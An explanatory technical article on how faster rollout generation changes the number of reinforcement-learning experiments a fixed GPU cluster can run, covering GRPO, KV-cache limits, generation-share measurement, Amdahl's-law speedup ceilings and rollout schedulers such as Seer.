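# How faster rollout generation changes the number of reinforcement-learning experiments a fixed cluster can run

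## What a reinforcement-learning experiment on a language model does with its GPUs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. The model writes many answers to a problem, a checking program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers apply RL after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a fixed body of text. Much of current models' ability in mathematics, programming and tool use comes from RL.

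In RL, a language model generates its own training data, and new data has to be generated throughout training because the model changes with every update. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements in which this generation takes from 49% to over 90% of the training time. Generating text faster therefore lets the same GPUs finish more experiments. How many more depends on what else happens in each training cycle and on whether the model still learns as much from the text.

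### One RL step

The *policy* is the model being trained, and a *rollout* is one complete attempt it makes at a task, including any tool calls. An *RL step* is one cycle of generating rollouts, scoring them, updating the policy's weights and sending the new weights to the software that generates rollouts.

The step begins with a batch of prompts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, used 48 mathematics problems per batch. A *serving engine*, software such as vLLM or SGLang that runs a model to generate text, holds a copy of the current weights and writes 16 rollouts for each problem, 768 in all. Each rollout could run to 12,288 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution, so a single step could generate up to about 11 million tokens.

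The 16 attempts at one problem form a group, and the group supplies the standard for judging each attempt. This is the idea of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that most open-weight models now use in some variant. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, and takes the baseline from the group's own scores. Each rollout receives an *advantage*:

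advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts reach the right answer and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely and those in the wrong rollouts less likely.

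If all the rollouts in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the GPU time spent generating the group is wasted. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this happens to a group of G rollouts with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. Gholipour and colleagues calculate that, with groups of eight, a problem the policy solves 90% of the time produces a wasted group 43% of the time, rising to 66% for a problem it solves 95% of the time. Larger groups help on hard problems but require proportionally more generation. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, give 8 or 16 as the usual group size and mention 64 for the difficult task of writing GPU code.

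Scoring takes little compute when a program only has to compare a final answer with the known one. It takes more when the system must run a test suite in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for executing code, or when another language model acts as judge.

Next, the training engine, which is separate software from the serving engine, runs the rollouts through the policy and records the logarithm of the probability it assigns to each token. The update uses these log-probabilities to compute a ratio, which is the token's probability under the weights now in training divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The method clips this ratio to keep any single batch from changing the policy too much. The training engine recomputes the probabilities because the two engines can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. This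 takes far less time than generation because all the tokens are already known and the GPU can process them in parallel.

The optimizer then updates the weights, and the system copies them to the serving engine. A pretraining step takes seconds, but *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied RL jobs from the development of production models, found that an RL step often takes minutes and sometimes more than an hour.

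### Why generation is slow

During *prefill*, a language model processes all the tokens in its prompt at once, in large matrix multiplications that keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy. During *decode*, it generates its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced vLLM, explains that decode takes a full pass through the model for every token and leaves most of the GPU's computing power unused.

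Decoding speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the GPU can fetch data from its own memory, because every pass has to fetch the weights. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that decoding a single sequence with 16-bit weights performs about one arithmetic operation per byte fetched, whereas an NVIDIA H100 can perform about 295 in the time it takes to fetch a byte. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill 16 GB and the H100 reads 3.35 TB a second, so each pass takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. A rollout generated on its own therefore cannot exceed about 210 tokens a second, and one of 14,000 tokens takes more than a minute, during which the arithmetic units are almost entirely idle.

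Batching makes decoding more efficient because one fetch of the model's weights serves every rollout in the batch. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100. Tokens per second rose almost in proportion to batch size up to 128 sequences, and kept rising up to 256.

Those measurements used short prompts. With long rollouts, memory ends the gain sooner. The engine stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the *KV cache* (named for the "keys" and "values" of the model's attention layers) to avoid recomputing the whole text at every token. The cache's size per token is 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number, which is 131,072 bytes for Llama 3 8B. A sequence of 16,384 tokens, the limit in most of Khatri and colleagues' runs, therefore takes up 2.1 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, and the model's weights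 use 16 GB of it, which leaves room for about 30 such sequences, or somewhat fewer in practice.

The cache also slows each pass, since every sequence has its own and the GPU must read all of them. With thirty rollouts near full length, the GPU reads 16 GB of weights and 64 GB of cache per pass. At the H100's bandwidth, that takes 24 milliseconds for 30 tokens, or 1,250 tokens a second. This is nearly seven times what one such rollout would generate alone. While the rollouts are still short, the gain is close to thirty times. Larger models and longer tasks tighten the limit further. By Singh's figures, one sequence of 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 70B needs 42 GB of cache.

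### Synchronous and asynchronous training

In *synchronous* RL, each update waits for every rollout from the current weights, and the next rollouts wait for the update. In *asynchronous* RL, training continues while rollouts arrive from slightly older weights, and a rollout's *staleness* is the number of updates by which those weights lag. Generation and training often run on separate pools of GPUs because memory bandwidth limits generation while arithmetic limits training (*Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) instead describes running both on the same GPUs, with training interrupting unfinished rollouts once enough samples have accumulated, and reports using asynchronous training for nearly all of its RL tasks. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026)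 still describes most large-scale RL as synchronous, but the work it cites for this dates from 2022, and Chen and colleagues report that asynchronous designs have become the norm in open-source training. A published speedup may therefore be measured against a synchronous baseline that is slower than what a well-run laboratory already has.

### How rollouts differ from customer traffic

Engineers developed serving engines to answer customers' requests, and RL researchers later adopted them. Serving and RL workloads differ enough that a technique that helps one can be useless or harmful for the other.

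A chat service has to start each reply quickly, but in RL no one is waiting for any particular rollout. An RL system knows its whole batch at the start of the step, can process it in any order, and can move on once enough of it is done. Zhou and colleagues conclude that scheduling built around latency targets is not worthwhile in RL, and they give running prefill and decode on separate GPUs as an example. Chen and colleagues used that arrangement in a run where a coding model's tool calls rose from 20 to 51. They considered it the right choice because so much of the work had become prefill, but they report no matching run without it. The two findings may describe different workloads, since the tool-use rollouts that Zhou and colleagues studied had at most ten turns.

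A chat service can return each answer as soon as it is ready, but synchronous training has to wait for the slowest rollout in the batch. Because no user is waiting for the output, however, the system can abandon a rollout before it finishes. *TAILROLL* (2026) builds on this option, since once enough rollouts in a group have finished to compare them, finishing the last one may add little to the update while delaying the whole step.

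The weights also change at every RL step. A KV cache computed before an update is no longer exact after it, and any helper model fitted to the policy gradually becomes a worse match. A company that serves a fixed model can tune its engine once and keep cached text for weeks.

When the engine generates many samples of one prompt, it can store the prompt's part of the cache once and share it across the group. vLLM has supported this from the beginning. The saving depends on the task. In the mathematics training that Zhou and colleagues recorded, 90% of the prompts were shorter than 200 tokens and the median output was 8,388 tokens, so there was very little to share. Coding agents start from long instructions and files, so they can save more.

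Finally, a customer receives only text, but the optimizer also uses the probabilities the model assigned to each token. A numerical error too small for a reader to notice in a reply still affects the probability ratio used to compute the update.

### Counting experiments

*Experiment capacity* is the number of comparable RL experiments that a fixed cluster can finish in a given period. It is roughly the available GPU-hours divided by the GPU-hours per experiment. Khatri and colleagues, working with an 8-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA GB200s, used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours for each of their first tests of a design choice and 16,000 for each run in the later, longer series. A cluster of 256 GB200s provides 184,320 GPU-hours in 30 days, enough for 46 of the smaller runs at 4,000 GPU-hours each or 11 of the larger ones.

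Comparable experiments must train the same model for the same number of steps. Otherwise, a laboratory could run more experiments just by making them smaller. Khatri and colleagues found that methods which look better with little compute can turn out worse with more, so halving the steps may reverse an experiment's result as well as halve its GPU time. They also showed that the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a stable run predict the next 8,000 well. A laboratory that stops runs early for this reason does save GPU time, but the saving doesn't come from faster generation and should be counted separately.

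Changing the rollout length requires the same care. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model learned more slowly at first but reached a higher final performance. A lower limit therefore reduces the compute per step but also changes the experiment. The number of samples per prompt seems to matter less. They tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 while keeping the total number of rollouts constant, and the learning curves hardly changed. However, cutting the samples without adding prompts shrinks the batch, and in the same study runs with smaller batches levelled off at a lower performance.

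That leaves seeds, the random starting values that make two runs of an identical recipe end differently. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book based on work with one or a few GPUs, gives the standard formula for the number of runs each of two recipes needs before a difference Δ between them is trustworthy:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × 2σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the spread between runs, and the two z values set the risks of a false alarm and of a missed effect. If the spread is 0.05 in accuracy, detecting a gain of five percentage points four times out of five takes about 16 runs per recipe. A three-point gain takes 44 and a two-point gain takes 99. The month of 46 small runs would therefore be enough to test for a five-point difference between two recipes, with 14 runs left over. Verma's spread comes from small-scale work and may not hold elsewhere. Khatri and colleagues ran their full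 recipe three times and estimated a margin of ±0.02 for its final performance. If that margin is read as a standard deviation, detecting a five-point difference would take only about three runs per recipe. A claim about capacity should therefore give the number of seeds, since the number of runs can be ten or more times the number of questions they answer.

### Effectiveness and throughput

Even with all of this held equal, the count can mislead, because a faster system may produce rollouts from which the policy learns less. Piché and colleagues separate the two effects. If R is the average reward, S the number of samples processed and t the time, then

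ΔR/Δt = ΔR/ΔS × ΔS/Δt

or, in words, learning speed = effectiveness × throughput. *Throughput* is the amount of rollout and training work that the system completes per unit of time, and *effectiveness* is how much the policy learns from a given amount of that work. A change that raises throughput by 50% and lowers effectiveness by 20% speeds up learning by only 20%, since 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

One way to keep GPUs busy is to generate a very large batch of rollouts and make many weight updates from it before generating again. In Piché and colleagues' experiments, this worked with up to 32 updates per batch, even though the last of the 32 used rollouts from a policy 31 updates old, but training diverged with 64 updates per batch.

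A researcher notices low throughput right away because the queue is long and few runs finish. Low effectiveness is harder to notice when every experiment runs for a fixed number of steps, because just as many runs finish on time. They end at a lower score, though, and the researcher can easily blame the idea being tested. If low effectiveness hurts one recipe more than another, the comparison between them may be wrong.

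Published results seldom cover both factors. Of the 80 methods in Gholipour and colleagues' survey, the published results for 50 show only a gain in the speed or cost of execution, those for 17 show only a reduction in the work needed for learning, and those for 12 show both. Gholipour and colleagues propose measuring the GPU-hours a method needs to reach a stated level of quality, and plotting them over a range of levels because some methods lead early and fall behind later. Any loss of effectiveness then shows up as extra GPU-hours or a failure to reach the target.

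## Measuring the generation share and the most that faster rollouts can give

The *generation share* is the fraction of an RL step's time spent generating rollouts. It caps the gain from faster generation, since the rest of the step takes as long as before. Published shares run from about 30% to over 95%. Doubling the speed of generation shortens the step by 15% if the share is 30%, and by nearly half if it is 95%. A team therefore has to measure its own share to know how much a technique would speed up its experiments.

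### Timing the stages

The measurement begins with a timer around each stage of the step. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, a study from NVIDIA, divide a synchronous step like this:

T_step = T_data + T_prepare + T_gen + T_logprob + T_train

Here T_data is the time for loading prompts, T_prepare is the time for copying the new weights to the serving engine and getting it ready, and T_gen is the time for generation. The training engine then recomputes the log-probabilities (T_logprob), and finally computes the advantages and updates the weights (T_train). When Iso and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems with 32 GB200 GPUs, generation took an average of 100.0 seconds of a 151.2-second step, or 66%. The other stages averaged 0.2 seconds for T_data, 1.9 for T_prepare,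 17.8 for T_logprob and 31.3 for T_train. With a version of the model that could already reason at length, generation took 133.6 of 185.3 seconds, or 72%, while the other stages took almost the same time as with the base model. Both runs used ordinary decoding, without the speculative decoding that the study then tested.

This list has no separate entry for scoring. Gholipour and colleagues time scoring as its own phase, which is safer for tasks that are slow to score.

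The stage times should add up to the length of the step, as NVIDIA's do. If they add up to less, the timers are missing some of the work. Each timer also has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops, because the program keeps running after it sends work to the GPU. Otherwise part of one stage's time is counted in the next.

A single step is not enough to measure the generation share, because the share varies from step to step. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports shares between 58.0% and 71.4% over the first 20 steps of a single run with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with a mean of 64.3%. In *RL in the Wild*, Zhou and colleagues describe a video task in which generation time rose sharply at step 62 because a few very long rollouts appeared. The right average share is total generation time divided by total step time. Averaging the percentages gives short steps too much weight. If generation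 takes 50 seconds of a 100-second step and 250 seconds of a 300-second step, the percentages average 67%, but generation took 75% of the total time.

The share also changes as the policy learns. In *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), the mean response of a 32-billion-parameter model grew from about 1,000 tokens to 10,000 in 320 steps. In NVIDIA's run from the base model, generation time climbed steeply over roughly the first 100 steps as short answers turned into long reasoning, so a measurement from the first hour would have understated the share for the rest of the run. The share can also fall if rollouts get shorter during training, as Zhou and colleagues found in a search task, where large models changed less than small ones. It makes sense to measure the share near the start, middle and end of a run, and again when the task changes.

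### Looking inside the generation stage

The total time spent on generation doesn't show which technique would help, because most techniques speed up only one part of it. That time includes prefill, decoding, waiting for tools, and idle time on GPUs that have run out of rollouts. Speculative decoding, for example, speeds up decoding but not prefill or tool calls.

The split between prefill and decoding time depends heavily on the task. Zhou and colleagues profiled the generation and training stages of four tasks and found that decoding took 85.4% of the time in programming but only 11.7% in video understanding, where prompts are long and answers short. Even infinitely fast decoding would cut the time for the video task by a factor of only 1.13, compared with 6.8 for programming. They also found that the serving engine's scheduling, which runs on the CPU, took up a considerable part of generation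 time. Scheduling needs a separate timer because the GPU is briefly idle while it runs.

To measure idling, one can log when each GPU finishes its last rollout and add up the time from then to the end of the stage. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) also measured the GPU time lost to decoding with too few rollouts left to be efficient. They ran all of a step's rollouts on one GPU, which keeps the batch as large as possible for as long as possible, and took the GPU-hours of that run as the minimum. They compared this minimum with ordinary synchronous training, in which the same GPUs alternate between generation and training. For an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics on eight H200s, idling wasted 15.2% of all GPU-hours, inefficient decoding 8.4%, and switching between generation and training 1.3%. For a model learning to write database queries over several turns,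 the losses were 30.0%, 9.8% and 3.6%.

These losses come from the *long tail*, the few very long rollouts that keep a batch unfinished while most GPUs are mostly idle. The tail also makes it easy to overestimate how much a technique speeds up generation, because the generation stage lasts until the last rollout finishes. *EfficientRollout* reports that in one step of Llama 3.1 8B, half the rollouts finished within 10 seconds, 90% within 16 and 99% within 30, but the last one took about 123 seconds. A technique that doubles decoding speed for large batches and has no effect on small ones might cut the first 30 seconds to 15 and leave the remaining 93 unchanged. A benchmark with full batches would show a speedup of 2×, but the generation stage would go from 123 seconds to 108, a speedup of 1.14×.

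### Published shares and why they differ

*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a rollout scheduler, reports the shares for three training workloads at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Generation took 84% of the time for Moonlight, a fairly small model, on 32 H800 GPUs. It took 63% for Qwen2-VL-72B, a model for images and text, on 128 GPUs, and 87% for the very large Kimi K2 on 256. Training took 14%, 31% and 10% respectively, and sending out the new weights took the remaining 2% to 6%. The table lists these figures with those of Zhou and colleagues, in order of mean output length.

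| Task | Mean output (tokens) | Generation share | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video understanding | 167 | about 30–40% in some runs | Zhou and colleagues |
| Images and text, Qwen2-VL-72B | 7,615 | 63% | Qin and colleagues |
| Programming | 9,329 | over 80% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Mathematics, Moonlight | 22,386 | 84% | Qin and colleagues |
| Mathematics, Kimi K2 | 38,959 | 87% | Qin and colleagues |

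The generation share rises consistently with output length, although the models, GPUs and software differ. Two comparisons, each within a single study, show the same pattern. Gholipour and colleagues measured a share of 49% on a workload with fairly short, production-style answers and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. When training 32-billion-parameter models, He and colleagues found shares of 91% for mathematics and 84% for code with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, and over 95% with a limit of 32,000 or more.

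The generation share depends on how long the rollouts actually get and how unevenly they finish, so the token limit alone predicts it poorly. *SortedRL* (2026) also refers to a limit of 16,000 tokens and puts generation at up to 70% of the computing resources. In one step that He and colleagues monitored, the first GPU to finish was then idle for about 76% of the generation stage. Much of a generation share like 91% can therefore be time that GPUs spend waiting.

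The number of GPUs assigned to each stage also changes the share. *PEARL* (2026) reports a generation share of 81.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model learning to fix software bugs, even though generation had four times as many GPUs as training. With an equal split, the share would presumably have been higher. A badly tuned serving engine also raises the generation share, while a badly tuned training engine lowers it.

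Some published figures are taken from other papers. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) opens by stating that generation accounts for more than 90% of total runtime, but later attributes this figure to the 2025 paper on OpenRLHF, another training framework. The figure does not describe *APRIL*'s own runs, which used models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on eight GPUs. Gholipour and colleagues nevertheless list *APRIL* among prior measurements of over 90%. The figure is believable for long outputs, since He and colleagues measured 91% and more, but *APRIL* is not further confirmation of it.

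### From the share to the step speedup

Let T be the length of the step, R the generation share, and s the factor by which generation gets faster. Generation took RT and now takes RT/s. Everything else still takes (1 − R)T. Dividing the old length by the new one gives

step speedup = T / (RT/s + (1 − R)T) = 1 / (R/s + 1 − R)

This is Amdahl's law, which applies whenever only part of a process gets faster. As s grows, R/s approaches zero, and the speedup approaches an upper limit of 1/(1 − R).

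In NVIDIA's 151.2-second step, generation takes 100 seconds. Doubling its speed shortens the step to 101.2 seconds, a speedup of 1.49×. If generation took no time, the remaining stages would still take 51.2 seconds, so the maximum speedup is 2.95×. For the 185.3-second step, the two speedups are 1.56× and 3.58×.

| Generation share | Generation 1.5× faster | 2× faster | 4× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
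| 35% | 1.13× | 1.21× | 1.36× | 1.54× |
| 49% | 1.20× | 1.32× | 1.58× | 1.96× |
| 66% (the 151.2-second step) | 1.28× | 1.49× | 1.98× | 2.95× |
| 84% | 1.39× | 1.72× | 2.70× | 6.25× |
| 91% | 1.44× | 1.83× | 3.15× | 11.1× |

An error in the measured generation share matters little for modest speedups but a lot for large ones. As the share rises from 84% to 91%, the gain from doubling generation speed rises only from 1.72× to 1.83×, while the maximum possible gain nearly doubles. A rough measurement is therefore enough for a team considering a technique expected to give a 1.5× speedup, but a team planning to rebuild its whole generation system because of the maximum possible gain needs a good one.

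Each increase in generation speed also reduces the gain from the next. After generation speed has doubled in the 151.2-second step, generation takes 50 of the remaining 101.2 seconds, or 49%. Doubling it again shortens the step to 76.2 seconds, a further speedup of 1.33×. To double the original number of steps per hour, generation would have to become 4.1 times as fast as it was at first. Recomputing log-probabilities and training would then take about two thirds of the step, and work on the training engine would probably save more time.

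The formula is also useful for checking claims. If a paper gives both the speedup of generation, s, and the speedup of the whole step, S, the baseline must have had a generation share of

R = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s)

provided that the other stages stayed the same. Gholipour and colleagues quote the results of ROSE, a system that borrows idle GPUs from customer traffic, as 1.2–1.5× for generation and 1.3–3.3× end to end. A step cannot gain more than the only stage that got faster, so a gain of 3.3× cannot come from one of 1.5×. As they point out, the two ranges use different baselines. For DORA, an asynchronous system, they quote 2.12× end to end and up to 8.2× for generation. If both came from the same configuration, the share would work out at 60%, which is believable, though a system that also changes how the stages overlap does not strictly meet the formula's condition.

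Much of a reported speedup can come from the choice of baseline. According to the same survey, another system, StreamRL, was 1.12–2.12× as fast as the widely used framework veRL, but only 1.06–1.41× as fast as a baseline built by StreamRL's own developers. Gholipour and colleagues ask researchers to name the baseline and its version with every claim, and to say whether it was tuned. For an end-to-end claim, they also ask for the baseline's generation share and for the mean, a high percentile and the relative spread of the response lengths. These figures help a reader judge whether the result would carry over to another workload.

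### Experiments per month

Suppose an experiment consists of 1,000 steps like NVIDIA's 151.2-second step. It occupies 32 GPUs for 42 hours, or 1,344 GPU-hours. A cluster of 256 GB200s runs eight such experiments at a time and finishes about 137 in 30 days. If generation were twice as fast, each experiment would take 28.1 hours and the cluster would finish about 205. If generation took no time, it would finish 405, which is the most that faster rollout generation alone can achieve on this cluster with the same experiments.

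Experiments also spend time outside the RL steps, starting up, evaluating the policy, saving the weights and recovering from failures. Faster rollouts leave most of this time unchanged, so a prediction of experiment capacity should count it with the stages other than generation. If it averages 15 seconds per step, doubling generation speed cuts the total from 166.2 to 116.2 seconds per step, a gain of 1.43× rather than the 1.49× calculated without it. Evaluation is a partial exception, because it consists largely of generation and may get faster too.

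### Generation and training on separate GPUs

When the same GPUs alternate between generation and training, a stage that takes 66% of the time also uses 66% of the GPU-hours. When the two stages run on separate GPUs, a stage's share of the time can differ greatly from its share of the GPU-hours. The job reserves both sets of GPUs for the whole step, even when some are idle, so generation's share of the GPU-hours equals its share of the GPUs.

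*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a 32-billion-parameter run that used 20 nodes (servers with several GPUs each) for generation and 8 for training. Generation therefore took 71% of the reserved GPU-hours. Its share of the GPU-hours actually used was higher, because the training nodes spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. *Olmo 3* reports that generation used about five times as many GPU-hours as training, but 20 nodes busy all the time and 8 nodes busy a quarter of the time would give a ratio of ten. For a 7-billion-parameter run with 7 generation nodes and 2 training nodes, the reported ratio is about fourteen, which is consistent with training nodes that wait 75% of the time.

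*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger asynchronous run, which lasted four weeks and was done by the company Reflection on about 10,500 GB300 GPUs. For each GPU used for training, 3.9 to 5.4 generated rollouts, so generation used 80% to 84% of the GPUs.

When generation and training run on separate GPUs, faster generation can raise experiment capacity without shortening a single step. Suppose a job has 12 generating nodes and 4 training nodes, all busy throughout. If generation becomes 1.5 times as fast, each step still takes as long, because training takes the same time as before. But the generating nodes are now idle a third of the time, so 8 can do the work of 12, and the job needs 12 nodes in total instead of 16. A 48-node cluster can therefore run four such jobs instead of three, which is 1.33× the experiment capacity.

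The step-speedup formula gives the same result if R is generation's share of the GPU-hours. That share is 12/16 = 0.75, so generating rollouts 1.5× as fast gives a speedup of 1/(0.75/1.5 + 0.25) = 1.33×. The maximum speedup is 4×, when the job would use only its four training nodes.

A team can remove only whole nodes, and each copy of the model must stay whole too. If generation became 1.4 times as fast, the job would need 8.6 generating nodes, which rounds up to 9, and the gain would be 16/13 = 1.23×. In the Kimi K2 setup of Qin and colleagues, one copy of the model occupies 32 GPUs, or four nodes, so a team could remove generating nodes only four at a time. Each remaining node also has to handle more rollouts, and if its memory was already full of KV caches, the extra rollouts have to queue. The team should therefore measure the speedup on 8 generating nodes before it reassigns the other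 4.

A team can also shorten the step by moving some nodes from generation to training instead of releasing them. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the ideal as training and generation taking equally long. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) compares different splits of a fixed number of GPUs. A split of 16 for training and 24 for generation worked well and ran nearly twice as fast as the baseline. With 32 GPUs generating, training never had to wait, but much of the generating capacity went unused. In the 16-node job, using 11 nodes for generation and 5 for training would make the step 1.25× faster, if training speeds up in proportion to its nodes.

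Training often doesn't scale well to more GPUs. Zhou and colleagues found that the training stage of a mathematics task took 301 seconds on 32 GPUs and 449 seconds on 128, because communication between the GPUs dominated the running time. When training scales this badly, it is better to release nodes for another experiment.

### Generation that training waits for

The generation share is harder to define in asynchronous training, because most generation happens while the training GPUs are working on earlier rollouts. In the open training framework described in *Miles v0.1* (2026), the serving engines pause only to install new weights. Faster generation then shortens the step only by reducing the time the trainer sits idle waiting for rollouts. This *exposed* generation time must replace T_gen in the formula for step speedup. It can be measured as the time between the trainer being ready for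 a batch and receiving it.

Iso and colleagues ran their reasoning model asynchronously, with 12 nodes for generation, 4 for training, and rollouts at most one update old. The step took 75.0 seconds, of which 10.4 were exposed generation time. Generation had 75% of the GPU-hours, but its exposed time was only 14% of the step, so eliminating that time could speed up the step by at most 75.0/64.6 = 1.16×. Speculative decoding cut exposed generation time to 0.6 seconds and the step to 60.5 seconds. The step got 14.5 seconds shorter, but exposed generation time fell by only 9.8 seconds, so something else must also have been faster in that run.

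Releasing nodes would increase experiment capacity by more than this ceiling suggests. Assume that the 12 generating nodes were always busy and that generation becomes 1.5 times as fast. If the job keeps all 16 nodes, each step takes at least 64.6 seconds, or 1,034 node-seconds, compared with 1,200 before, so capacity rises to at most 1.16 times its original level. If the job releases 4 generating nodes, each step still takes 75 seconds but uses only 900 node-seconds, so capacity rises to 1.33 times its original level.

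Step times can also exaggerate a gain when the runs use different numbers of nodes. The synchronous version of the same training took 185.3 seconds per step on 8 nodes. The asynchronous version was about 2.5 times as fast, but it used 16 nodes. If the nodes and the batch were otherwise the same, it used 1,200 node-seconds per step instead of 1,482, so a fixed cluster could run only 1.24 times as many experiments.

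The 32-billion-parameter run in *Olmo 3* was asynchronous, but much of its generation time was still exposed, since its trainer waited 75% of the time. Faster generation could have shortened those steps by up to a factor of four before training became the limit. Eliminating the wait is not always best, though. According to *Part II: ROLL Flash*, a modest wait for fresh rollouts avoids wasted GPU time and helps keep training stable, because the policy learns from more recent data.

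## Batching and scheduling rollouts of very different lengths

A GPU generates rollouts efficiently only while its batch is full, and the batch is hard to keep full when rollouts differ greatly in length. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and tasks graded by another model. Three quarters of the responses ended within about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to the limit of 16,000. A scheduler decides which rollouts run, when, and on which GPU. Some schedulers shorten the step without changing the data the policy learns from, while others save time by changing that data slightly.

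### Continuous batching

The simplest way to batch is to start a fixed set of rollouts together and start the next set when all of them have finished. Each slot in the batch then stays empty from when its rollout finishes until the longest one does. Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026) calculated this waste in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, using 39,000 responses from a 32-billion-parameter model. Fixed batches left 32% of token positions empty, and grouping prompts by predicted length reduced this to 22%.

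*Continuous batching* avoids the problem by letting the batch change between decoding passes. As soon as a rollout ends, the engine frees its KV cache and starts a waiting rollout in its place, while the others continue. vLLM and SGLang both work this way, so most teams already have the speedup over fixed batches.

Suppose an engine can run four rollouts at once and generates 100 tokens a second for each. A step needs twelve rollouts: eleven of 2,000 tokens, which take 20 seconds each, and one of 10,000 tokens, which takes 100 seconds. Three fixed batches of four take 20 + 20 + 100 = 140 seconds in any order. With continuous batching, the total time depends on when the long rollout starts. If it starts first, the eleven short ones finish in the other three slots within 80 seconds, and generation ends after 100. If it is last in the queue, it starts after 40 seconds and runs alone for the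 final 80, so generation takes 140 seconds, the same as with fixed batches.

No order can bring the time below 100 seconds, even though the total work would take only 80 seconds if it were split evenly across the four places. The system can get below 100 only by decoding the long rollout faster or by not waiting for it to finish.

### Memory that fills as rollouts grow

The example assumes a fixed number of places, but the number of rollouts that fit in memory falls as they get longer. With Llama 3 8B, the H100 can hold about 240 rollouts of 2,000 tokens or about 30 of 16,384 tokens.

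If the engine admits 240 rollouts at the start and most of them keep growing, it runs out of memory and has to *preempt* some, deleting their caches and returning them to the queue. When a preempted rollout resumes, the engine has to recompute its whole cache from the text. Qin and colleagues counted 13,686 preemptions in one 9,600-rollout step of Qwen2-VL-72B. Admitting only 30 rollouts avoids preemption, but seven eighths of the cache memory is still empty when each has reached 2,000 tokens.

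Spreading each copy of the model over more GPUs leaves more memory for the cache, but the GPUs must then exchange data on every pass. Gao and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model and a limit of 32,000 tokens. In steps with many rollouts running at once, using two GPUs per copy instead of one cut preemptions from 5,199 to 4,102 and generation time from 1,029 to 768 seconds. In steps with fewer but longer rollouts, the same change raised generation time from 1,172 to 1,284 seconds. The best number of GPUs per copy therefore depends on the number and length of the rollouts, and it can change during a run.

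### Where the long tail comes from

In the same Qwen2-VL-72B step, the long tail took nearly half of the roughly 70 minutes of generation. Much of this came from poor scheduling. The last 5% of rollouts to finish were long, with an average length in the top 15%. Like the long rollout at the end of the queue in the example, they started too late, on average after 42% of the time had passed.

The load was also uneven because the usual frameworks send all the rollouts for one prompt to the same copy of the model, and these rollouts tend to be similarly long. A copy that receives several hard prompts is still generating long after the others have finished. The gap between the first copy to finish and the last was 70% of the generation time, and the average copy was idle for 1,580 seconds.

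### Seer

Seer, the scheduler that Qin and colleagues built at Moonshot AI, keeps training strictly synchronous and uses the similarity of rollouts within a group to start the long ones early. It works as follows:

1. Seer splits each group into separate rollouts and each rollout into chunks of limited length. After every chunk, the scheduler can continue the rollout on a different copy of the model. It can therefore run many rollouts while they are short and fewer as their caches grow.
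2. The KV caches go into a pool that all the servers share, held in ordinary memory and on solid-state disks. When a rollout moves, its cache moves with it and nothing has to be recomputed. The scheduler prefers the server that already holds most of the cache, unless that server has too much other work.
3. One rollout from each group runs early as a probe. Probes have priority over other rollouts, and short probes go first, so the probes still running after a while point to the prompts with long answers.
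4. The scheduler estimates a group's length as that of its longest finished rollout. If none has finished, it assumes the maximum.
5. The remaining rollouts start in order of estimated length, longest first. Now and then the scheduler picks one from a neglected group so that no group waits indefinitely.

Seer also speeds up decoding by using text from a group's other rollouts as guesses for speculative decoding.

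Moving the caches takes little time. Even for Qwen2-VL-72B, which has the largest cache per token of the three models tested, the transfers in a whole generation stage totaled about 3 TB and took less than 0.1% of the stage's time. The pool never filled more than half of the memory set aside for it.

Qin and colleagues tested Seer on up to 256 H800 GPUs, using the same three workloads whose generation share they had measured. Compared with veRL running the same version of vLLM, Seer generated 44% to 104% more tokens per second and cut the time spent solely on the last 10% of rollouts (the tail) by 72% to 94%. For Moonlight, the generation stage shrank from 3,910 to 2,181 seconds, and the tail from 1,817 to 278 seconds.

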